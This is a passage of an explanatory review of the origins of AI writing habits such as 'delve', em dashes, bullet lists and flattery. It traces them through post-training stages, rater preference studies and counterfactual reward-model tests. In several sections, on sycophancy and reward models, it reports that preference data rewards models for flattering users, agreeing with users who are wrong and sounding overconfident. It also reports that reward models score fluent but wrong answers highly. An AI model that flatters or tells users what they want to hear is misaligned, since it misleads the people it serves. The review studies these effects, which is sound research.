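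The pilot came too late to properly test whether raters' tastes produced "delve", although its result seems to contradict that idea. By 2024 many people associated the word with ChatGPT, and Juzek and Ward suspect that their participants were wary of it. The people who judged GPT-3.5's answers in 2022 had no such reason to avoid it. Making ChatGPT include words like "surpasses" also made some of the abstracts worse. The pilot therefore left the question open, and Juzek and Ward returned to it in a later experiment.

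### The em dash

There is even less agreement about the em dash. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, traces the models' heavy use of it to pretraining. GPT-3.5 hardly used the dash, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, used it about ten times as often. Between the two models, he argues, AI companies began scanning printed books for better training text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024. If the scanned books were older than the pirated ones companies had used before, they would have contained more dashes, because English writers used the dash most around 1860.

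The timing is suggestive, but the number of dashes doesn't fit the theory that models learned their punctuation from old books. According to the study that Goedecke cites, dashes peaked at about 3.5 per 1,000 words and now stand at 2.5 to 2.75. Even a model trained only on typical prose from 1860 would use about 30 per cent more dashes than modern writers, far short of a tenfold rise. Some classics have many more dashes, such as *Jane Eyre*, which has one every 90 words, but a company scanning millions of books gets mostly ordinary ones. Goedecke himself wonders why the models don't sound like *Moby-Dick* if they learned their punctuation from books of that age. He calls the theory "pure speculation" in *The Em Dash*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible.

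The same episode includes a much simpler explanation from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told an interviewer that many users liked em dashes, "so we added more em dashes", and that there were now too many. If he is right, OpenAI deliberately catered to its users' tastes, and no hidden bias is needed to explain the habit. But he didn't say how OpenAI added them, and an offhand answer about one company can't explain why Claude and DeepSeek's models also used the dash so often.

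In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that both pretraining and post-training shape how models use em dashes. Much of the web's best-organized text uses Markdown, which marks lists, headings and bold type with dashes, asterisks and other symbols. Freeburg suggests that models learn from this text to treat dashes as boundaries between ideas, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation.

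Freeburg asked twelve assistants for 1,000-word essays on ten topics, first without conditions and then in "flowing prose" without Markdown formatting. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the assistants.

| Model | No conditions | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
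| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 assistants | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. Em dashes were hardest to remove from GPT-4.1, which still used 3.86 per 1,000 words in a separate run that banned them outright.

The dashes that GPT-4.1 still used when told to write only prose are poor evidence for the Markdown theory, because the instruction didn't mention dashes, and semicolons would presumably have survived as well. Claude's results support the theory better. An instruction aimed at headings and lists removed 98 per cent of Claude's dashes, as one might expect if dashes and formatting were connected, although the request for "flowing" prose could have had the same effect. Across the twelve models, those that used more formatting also tended to use more dashes (a correlation of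 about 0.57), but Opus 4.6 used very little formatting and had one of the highest dash rates.

A proper test needs a base model, and Freeburg had only one pair, Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words and the assistant used none. The assistant's result is well supported, since the Llama assistants also wrote about 40,000 words in the main experiment without a dash. The base model's rate is less certain because it comes from four dashes in 8,186 words, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. Freeburg takes the 0.49 as a sign of a latent tendency from pretraining, but it is well below the human average. If training on Markdown had made Llama especially prone to using dashes, one would expect its base model to use more than people do. Post-training also reduced the model's Markdown formatting, from 28 instances to 5. Freeburg admits that the theory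 is hard to refute, because it can explain a high rate as amplification by post-training and a low rate as suppression.

The habit may still have begun in pretraining, even though post-training can raise the rate to ten or cut it to zero. Reinforcement learning needs a few instances of a habit to strengthen, and a base model that writes one dash in 2,000 words supplies them. One developer's reward may then make the dash common while another's eliminates it. The final rate is therefore good evidence about post-training but very weak evidence about where the first dashes came from. However, nearly every mark and word in English "began" in pretraining in this sense. A pretraining origin therefore explains how an assistant could come to overuse the dash, but not why it overuses the dash rather than the semicolon.

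### One stage at a time

A few developers publish a copy of the model after every stage of post-training, so researchers can count a habit in each copy and see at which stage it appears. The best-known of these models are OLMo and Tülu, from the Allen Institute for AI. Their recent versions go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

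*Not X, but When* found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization both tended to make the Mandarin version of "not X but Y" more common. Imitating example answers can therefore increase this habit before a model is trained on any preference data.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) examined one-word answers. Across many questions, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the answer most popular among other models 23 per cent of the time. This rose to 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and changed little in later stages. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. That explanation is less convincing for "serendipity", a word many assistants often choose. The base model never chose it when asked about 200 times to pick a word, and it appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. The word is rare in the training data, but one set of examples, which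 shows the model how to use software tools, includes an imaginary random-word generator that returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. These examples probably don't reflect anyone's taste in words, and nobody has shown that they caused the habit.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found that a habit's origin is related to how stable it is. They asked OLMo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, then put the same questions in everyday situations. Asked for a random butterfly, the base model already said "Monarch" 93 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model always did, and it nearly always chose the Monarch for a birthday invitation too. Asked for a random number, the base model always said 1, while the fine-tuned model usually said 42, but seldom when the question was about a raffle ticket. Over the whole of post-training, the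 share of questions with a stable favourite like the Monarch rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 per cent, while the share with a favourite that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent, increasing at every stage. If stylistic habits behave the same way, a tic that persists however the prompt changes is more likely to come from pretraining than one that appears only in certain requests. However, the researchers tested choices of answer, and sentence patterns may behave differently.

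The stages don't have the same effects in every model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of likely next words when OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the range by 42.3 per cent and preference optimization by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference optimization had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 had learned from its example answers. Later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others with no clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them.

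*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a GPT model judged some of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 7B assistant, so a habit learned from them needn't reflect human taste. The paper also describes versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference pairs. Counting tics in those versions would be a good way to find out which habits can develop without either.

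Comparing training stages also shows that a habit of style and one of substance can change in opposite directions in the same model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how far a user's stated opinion changes a model's verdict. Post-training increased this kind of agreement in all four open model families the paper examined. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest increase came with preference optimization, where the effect rose from 19 to 42 points. The same stage reduced the model's use of "serendipity", a habit it had picked up during supervised fine-tuning, to 7 per cent of its answers. Tracking only that word would therefore have missed the increase in agreement.

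## Studies of raters and preference data

A habit's growth during preference training, as seen in OLMo, doesn't prove that anyone liked it. The most direct test is to show people pairs of texts with more or less of the habit and record which they choose. Juzek and Ward tried this in a pilot in India with "delve" and similar words, but by then too many people associated those words with ChatGPT, so they tried again with words less associated with it.

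### A slight preference for "AI words"

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that post-training might have made more common. They gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the assistant used it 51.4 times. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2 per million, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9.

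The largest percentages are unreliable. The base model wrote about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means it used "nuanced" once or twice, and a single extra use would have cut the percentage by a third or more. "Radar" also rose by about 2,600 per cent, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the assistant kept to the subject. But the list as a whole seems reliable. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves.

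Juzek and Ward then needed pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 real abstracts to keywords, and Llama's assistant write 500 new versions of each, about 100 words long. They threw out every version with one of the 21 notorious words from their earlier study, and scored the rest by adding up the scores of their words:

score of a word = percentage increase from base model to assistant / 1,000

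Juzek and Ward scored versions of abstracts by the words they contained. "Nuanced" added 8.3 to a version's score, while "of", whose use had risen by 2 per cent, added 0.002. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences, while matching the two versions for length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

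Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people online, 90 per cent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, so that the group would resemble the workers AI companies hire. Participants saw two versions of a text side by side and chose the one they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward discarded almost half of the participants, mostly because they missed instructions in the text to click a particular button. Of the 4,039 ratings that remained, 52.4 per cent favoured the version with more of the words.

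In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.10, so their theory depends heavily on training to amplify it.

Whether the preference exists is less certain than the paper suggests. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about 19 of them and each pair received about 135. If one version of an abstract happened to be better written, raters could have chosen it many times. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that accounts for these repeated ratings, and it gave the same estimate, 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score measures the distance from zero, but an even split would be 0.5. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 49 to 55.5 per cent, which includes an even split.

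The pairs containing "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it included that word, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Because "nuanced" adds so much to the score, these pairs had the largest differences and should have produced the strongest preference. Juzek and Ward, who noticed the reversal only after collecting the data, suggest that participants noticed the word and disliked it, as may have happened with "delve" in India. If so, raters favour such words only until they learn to recognize them, and a model trained on preference data from 2022 would learn a different vocabulary from one trained on data from 2026.

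The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the words. Llama wrote each version from scratch, so the two abstracts in a pair also differ in their sentences and details. Juzek and Ward mention that constructions like "It's not about X, it's about Y" might tend to occur alongside the words and lead raters to prefer the abstracts that contain them. They saw no such pattern when they read through the pairs, but they couldn't rule it out. The word list might also partly reflect supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward assume that this stage doesn't cause overuse, but OLMo's "serendipity" is a reason to doubt that.

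### The outsourced-English hypothesis

The theory that "delve" came from African raters' English goes back to Alex Hern's Guardian article *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (April 2024). Hern wrote that a useful chatbot takes hundreds of thousands of hours of human feedback, and that AI companies buy that work in parts of the global south where English speakers are cheap to hire. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) spread the idea on his blog, calling it "a pretty solid theory".

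A quarrel on X had just made the theory more plausible. Paul Graham, an investor and essayist, wrote that the word "delve" in a stranger's email proposing a project was a sign of ChatGPT. The Nigerian news site TheCable reported that his post drew criticism from Nigerians. Many of them considered "delve" an ordinary word.

There is some support for two parts of the theory, that companies outsource rating and that Nigerians use the word "delve". But nobody has shown that the people who rated ChatGPT's early answers were Nigerian, or that they preferred answers with "delve" in them. The best-known report of OpenAI hiring in Africa, a 2023 Time investigation that Juzek and Ward cite, was about Kenyans whose work was meant to make ChatGPT less toxic, which is a different job from picking the better-written answer.

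Juzek and Ward had searched for a variety of English in which the 21 words are common and found none, but the collections they searched were too small to be conclusive. Their 2025 experiment is also inconclusive. It excluded "delve", and it had no British or American participants for comparison. Even if its African raters did prefer words like "underscore", British or American raters might prefer them just as much.

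Evidence from other languages counts somewhat against the theory. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found that words for care and rigour, emphasis, and importance are among the most overused in several languages. Nigerian English can't have directly supplied the non-English words. The finding isn't decisive, because a model might still learn a habit from feedback on English answers and carry it over into Czech. But it suggests that the habit is about expressing certain meanings more than using the vocabulary of one dialect.

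According to *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), some people came to believe that Nigerian usage reached the models through web pages in their training text rather than through raters. But "delves" was far rarer in Juzek and Ward's substitutes for the training data than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so copying alone is an unlikely explanation.

*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) argues that Hern and others who repeated his claim treat African English as a quirk, a departure from the real standard. This objection matters for how a tic is defined, though not for whether raters passed on the word. "Delve" is overused only compared with some group of writers, and the academics who first complained about it mostly worked in Europe and North America. If the raters write differently from the users, an assistant can match the expectations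 of one group and irritate the other.

### Raters in a hurry

Formal African English and ChatGPT's prose could also resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a Kenyan writer who says that ChatGPT writes like him. He learned the style for a primary-school exam in which a forty-minute composition could decide a child's future. Teachers drilled lists of "wow words", so people in the essays always "strode purposefully" instead of walking. The blog points out that in both the exam and chatbot training, a writer under pressure to sound clever tries to impress a reader who may not be a good judge of style.

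Juzek and Ward raise the similar possibility that raters skimming unfamiliar material may treat certain words as a sign of quality. A rater who can't tell whether an abstract about protein folding is right can still notice that it sounds like a scientist wrote it. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone's dialect, and it would apply equally to headings, bold type and a confident tone.

There is good evidence that many raters hurry. In Juzek and Ward's study, 158 of the 400 participants did not pass both attention checks, although the pay averaged $15 an hour. Surge AI says that the volunteers who vote on the website Chatbot Arena also hurry and don't check facts, but Surge sells the work of paid raters, so it has an interest in criticizing volunteers.

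But evidence that raters hurried doesn't show that hurrying causes the preference. Juzek and Ward removed the people who failed the checks or answered implausibly fast, so their 52.4 per cent comes from the more careful half. If haste were the whole explanation, the remaining raters should have shown little preference. Adding the discarded ratings back wouldn't help much, since random clicks don't reflect a preference. A better experiment would recruit raters in several countries and randomly give them either thirty seconds or five minutes for each pair. The preference should vary by country if dialect matters, and with the time allowed if haste does.

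### What millions of words of answers have in common when they win

Most data on preferences comes from ordinary votes, in which the two answers differ in many ways at once. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

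P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + g × s)))

Here d is the difference in strength between the two models, s is the difference in a style feature between their answers, and g is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, s is the difference in length divided by the total length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The other features were headings, lists and bold type.

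When style was controlled for, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Of the style features, length had by far the largest weight. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emojis and for tone, as judged by a Gemini model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking once the formula accounted for this.

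These adjustments can't isolate the effect of style on votes because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, longer answers may also be better. The effect of tone is also hard to isolate. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, apparently because some visitors ask the models to insult them and then vote for the one that does.

Counting a few features chosen in advance can also miss what voters care about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the features instead. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, and trained a small neural network to express each difference using a few of 32 recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers measured how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning,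 with length held constant. They did this for seven datasets, leaving out questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics.

Raters preferred formatted answers almost everywhere. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. But raters disagreed about this more than about anything else, and the researchers estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs. An assistant trained on the average preference would give those people lists too.

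Other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection of judgements by paid raters. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while raters in PRISM, whose conversations are often about subjects like abortion and religion, disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. *HumT DumT* (2025) also found that people slightly preferred less human-sounding answers across several datasets. A model's writing habit may therefore reflect only which dataset its developer used.

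Some of the results make raters' taste an unlikely source of heavy hedging, one of the oldest complaints about assistants. In HH-RLHF, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 points less likely to win. PRISM's raters liked a neutral tone on contentious subjects, but they also penalized models for declining to give any opinion. The stock hedge on a question about cactuses more likely came from another source, such as written guidelines or example answers.

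The dislike of uncertainty also shows how a reasonable preference could damage substance. Raters may have rejected vague answers because a useful one was available, but a model trained on their choices could learn never to admit doubt, and its calibration would suffer. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF increased overconfidence. They can't tell which features caused people's votes, because their own results are correlations, but they note that a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies good answers as easily as one that people want.

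### Substance and flattery

Prolific, whose platform Juzek and Ward used to find participants, ran the largest recent study. *The State of HUMAINE* covers 116,536 conversations with 51 models up to June 2026. In each comparison, someone in Britain or the United States talked with two anonymous models and rated them on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the interaction went, and trust and ethics. They also picked an overall winner or declared a tie. The 23,707 participants produced 50,769 clear verdicts.

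Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in how people judge, such as whether one quality decides the choice or all of them favour the same answer. Nationality still had a small effect on the results, and some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other. The study weakens the general idea that a rater's background determines what wins, but it can't test Hern's theory because it included nobody in Africa.

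The participants also struggled to separate style from substance. A single factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variation in the five ratings, which suggests that most people formed an overall impression and gave similar marks for everything. Asking raters to mark accuracy and style separately, as some developers do, may not produce independent judgements.

On the whole, the participants preferred good answers. Prolific had language models score the conversations for effectiveness, flattery and length. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were about 2.5 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Longer answers did not have an advantage, unlike in the Arena results from 2024. The two studies had different voters and models and took place in different years, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

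Flattery, however, did help answers win votes. The usual measure is an odds ratio, here the factor by which an answer's odds of winning change when its lead in some quality grows by one standard deviation. For sycophancy, it was 1.33 in the pooled votes. After Prolific adjusted for some models being stronger than others, it fell to 1.12, compared with 1.28 for effectiveness. An odds ratio of 1.12 turns an even contest into one of about 53 to 47, close to the advantage that Juzek and Ward found for their words. Flattery helped good and bad answers equally. Overconfident answers did slightly better than those with well-judged confidence.

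Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn a bonus for sycophancy more than twice its real size. This makes sense, because a reward model receives only the answers and can't correct for which model wrote them. Prolific attributes the overestimate to weak models that happen to flatter, which is harder to accept, because flattery by models that usually lose would make the pooled figure too low. The figure would be too high if the models that win for other reasons flattered more. The reward for flattery within a model is therefore better supported than Prolific's explanation of the overestimate.

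But agreeing with a user isn't always sycophantic, because the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, separated agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones. They had a language model check the claims that users made in three preference datasets and grade how far each answer endorsed them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer won, minus the percentage in which it lost.

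| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| About morals or relationships, and wrong | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is for agreeing with users who were right. Agreeing with a user who was wrong about a moral or personal matter helped a response much less in HH-RLHF and slightly hurt it in Community Alignment. On Arena, it helped more than agreeing with a user who had a fact right. An Arena voter may have just described a quarrel with a friend and be choosing between an answer that takes their side and one that doesn't.

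Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who like it. They add that even well-founded votes for agreement could mislead a model. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can predict the votes quite well by rewarding agreement in general, and it will then also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

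### Preferences that come from the answers' authors

Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the use of bold and italics was relevant to 60 per cent of Arena's comparisons but only 2 per cent of PRISM's. PRISM therefore provides very little evidence of whether its raters like bold type. Movva and colleagues found a more misleading case in Community Alignment, where mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason. The model that wrote the answers had been instructed to express diverse values, and it had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant.

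Some preference data involves no choice by a rater or even an AI judge. A recent shortcut is to have a large model and a small model from the same family answer each prompt, and to label the large model's answer as the better one. It usually is better, but the label also favours every habit that distinguishes the large model from the small one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single habit gives away. If the large model shows the habit in a share p of its answers and the small model in a share q, then someone who guesses the label from the habit alone, and tosses a coin when the answers don't differ, will be right with probability

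1/2 + |p − q| / 2

Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the small one in 30 per cent. Bullet points alone then identify the "better" answer 75 per cent of the time, although nobody has said they prefer them. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because their habits still differ by the same amount.

The differences in real pairs can be very large. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 0.6B, the larger model's answer was longer 82 per cent of the time. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, but they differed in other ways. On mathematics problems, the researchers trained a simple classifier on eleven features of layout, such as bold type and the symbols around the final answer. Given a "better" and a "worse" answer, it ranked the "better" one higher 83 per cent of the time for one pair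 of models and 100 per cent for another.

Models trained on such data learned to tell the labels apart without improving much at the tasks. Curci and colleagues trained six models on answers from the two Qwen3 models and, separately, on the original version of the dataset, in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had compared them. The original data raised the average benchmark score of all six models, while the Qwen3 data lowered it for three and raised it less for the other three. During training, however, models learning from a single pair of generators gave the "better" answer the higher implied score much more reliably, as one would expect if they were relying on a shortcut.

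The researchers didn't remove the habits from the answers and retrain, so they haven't proved that style caused the poor results. The original dataset also had the advantage of a judge. To separate the effect of style from that of the judge, they had nine models write the answers, again without a judge. The average result improved for three of the four models they tested but remained well below that of the original data.

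The same thing can happen with human raters. If the more accurate of two models also uses "underscore" more often, raters who choose its answers for their accuracy will also favor the word, and a reward model may learn to reward both. Juzek and Ward avoided this by having the same model write both abstracts in every pair, but few preference datasets are built this way. The problem also complicates the evidence from open models such as OLMo 3, whose developers, according to Curci and colleagues, used the large-and-small shortcut for part of their preference data. A habit that appears in OLMo 3 after preference optimization may therefore have come from the larger model, even if no rater preferred it.

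## Tests of reward models with answers altered only in style

Preference data mixes style with quality, so researchers can't tell from a reward model's scores for ordinary answers which of the two it has learned to reward. They therefore test reward models with counterfactual pairs, in which two versions of an answer differ only in style.

### How a counterfactual pair works

Here is a pair for the question about the cactus, with invented answers and scores. The first answer is a sentence:

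> Give your cactus bright light, use a pot that drains and let the soil dry out between waterings.

The second gives the same advice as a list:

> - Give your cactus bright light.
> - Use a pot that drains.
> - Let the soil dry out between waterings.

Suppose a reward model gives the sentence 1.4 and the list 1.9. The advice is identical, so the extra 0.5 must come from the layout. One pair could be a fluke, so researchers repeat the test with many questions. If the list leads by 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 in five pairs, it scores higher in four of them, and the skew towards lists is

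4 / 5 = 80 per cent

The skew measures how often a feature wins, not by how much. A bonus of only 0.01 would produce a skew of 100 per cent if the answers were otherwise identical. *DynaCF* (2026) instead removes the style from the answer that raters preferred and checks whether the reward model still scores it above the one they rejected. If it doesn't, the model's correct ranking had depended on style.

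A correlation is weaker evidence because features occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of comparing the average scores of positive and negative answers. If the negative answers contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negativity as well.

Counterfactual pairs can also mislead, because the language model that usually writes the altered answers tends to change more than researchers asked for. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing those two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again, the score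 stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference.

Rewriting twice works only if the language model makes the same incidental changes in both directions. This is plausible for spelling but less so for length, because lengthening an answer always changes something else too. Even so, when Reber and colleagues applied this correction to several leading open reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They think the well-known "length bias" may be mostly a product of how people measured it.

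### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features. These are their examples for a question about the benefits of exercise:

- **Length:** a long sentence about "consistent physical activity" replaces a short one that makes much the same points.
- **Structure:** a numbered list replaces prose.
- **Jargon:** "hemodynamic homeostasis" replaces healthy blood pressure.
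- **Flattery:** the answer opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"
- **Vagueness:** many general claims, such as that exercise "supports health", replace a few specific ones.

They made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The questions for flattery expressed an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is "just lazy", and those for vagueness were about research on language processing. They scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on a popular collection of preference data from the company Skywork. They also showed the pairs to three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human verdict.

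The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people chose it equally often. The models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7 per cent. The figures for jargon were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent, so the models' scores barely favoured either answer, while most people chose the one without jargon. The models scored the vague answer higher about 61 per cent of the time, again well above the human rate. On flattery they did slightly better than people, who chose the flattering answer about half the time. The AI judges did much worse, choosing it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs.

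Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a model and the human majority chose different answers in the same pair. They call this rate miscalibration, although it doesn't measure how confident an answer sounds. It averaged 39.4 per cent for the reward models and exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. The jargon result is no better than chance, since a model that scored the jargon-filled answer higher in a random 47.5 per cent of pairs would disagree with the human majority about 49 per cent of the time.

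The disagreement over length and flattery is harder to interpret because the raters often disagreed with each other. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, and on 19 of the 85 flattery pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree about a quarter of the time. Another three raters could easily have reversed many of these verdicts, so a model could disagree with 40 per cent of them without being badly wrong. The overall rates are more reliable than the verdicts on single pairs, and the gap between 60.1 and 33.7 per cent is too large to be explained by noise.

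The vagueness result has different problems. The questions were too technical for ordinary participants, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, and they knew what they had designed the vague answers to test. In the example they print, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points, while the specific one is prose, so part of the apparent reward for vagueness may be a reward for structure.

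### From the training data to the scores

To see where the skews came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. For length, flattery and vagueness, the link between the feature and the preferred answer was about as strong as in the study's own human judgements. People in the study mostly preferred shorter answers, so the training data is a less obvious source of the skew towards length.

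The 65.5 per cent and 89.5 per cent preferences for structure measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that training strengthened the preference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that had learned the 65.5 per cent preference exactly would give structured answers a bonus of about 0.64. In pairs that were otherwise identical, that bonus would make the structured answer score higher every time. There is better evidence that the models departed from people's preferences. Averaged over the five features, more of a feature went with a higher score (a correlation of 0.36) but with a slightly lower chance that people would choose the answer (−0.12).

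Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with more training. For each feature, they made 500 to 1,000 training pairs by taking pairs in which neither answer had the feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the models to keep scoring the other answer higher. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
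|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The reward models had not favoured structure or flattery more than people did, so reducing that preference moved them away from human judgement. The new pairs trained the models to treat a feature as a sign of a bad answer, when the aim was for it not to affect their scores. GPT-4o also wrote the test answers from the same kind of instructions, so some of the gain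 may come from the models learning to recognize its way of adding jargon or vagueness.

### If people want lists

A feature that raises a score is a bias only if it doesn't make the answer better, and many people find lists easier to follow. Comparing reward models' choices with people's is a partial test of whether a preference is a bias. People chose the lists as often as the models did, which suggests that the models' preference for structure isn't one. The models' preferences for length and jargon do seem to be biases, because most participants preferred the shorter or plainer answer.

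This comparison can't detect a weakness that people and reward models share. The reward models seem to do well on flattery only because people chose the flattering answer so often. Looking only at the majority's choice also hides differences in taste, such as the preference of some Community Alignment raters for paragraphs.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on 1,000 ordinary pairs in which one answer was at least 30 per cent longer and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher therefore disagrees with the raters. But a model that always favoured the shorter answer would get a perfect score, even though people often have good reason to want a longer one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward made reward models less accurate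 overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

### Style against correctness

Questions with a known right answer avoid some of these difficulties, because a wrong answer is worse however well it reads. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. A reward model scored a correct answer at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by 0.01. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

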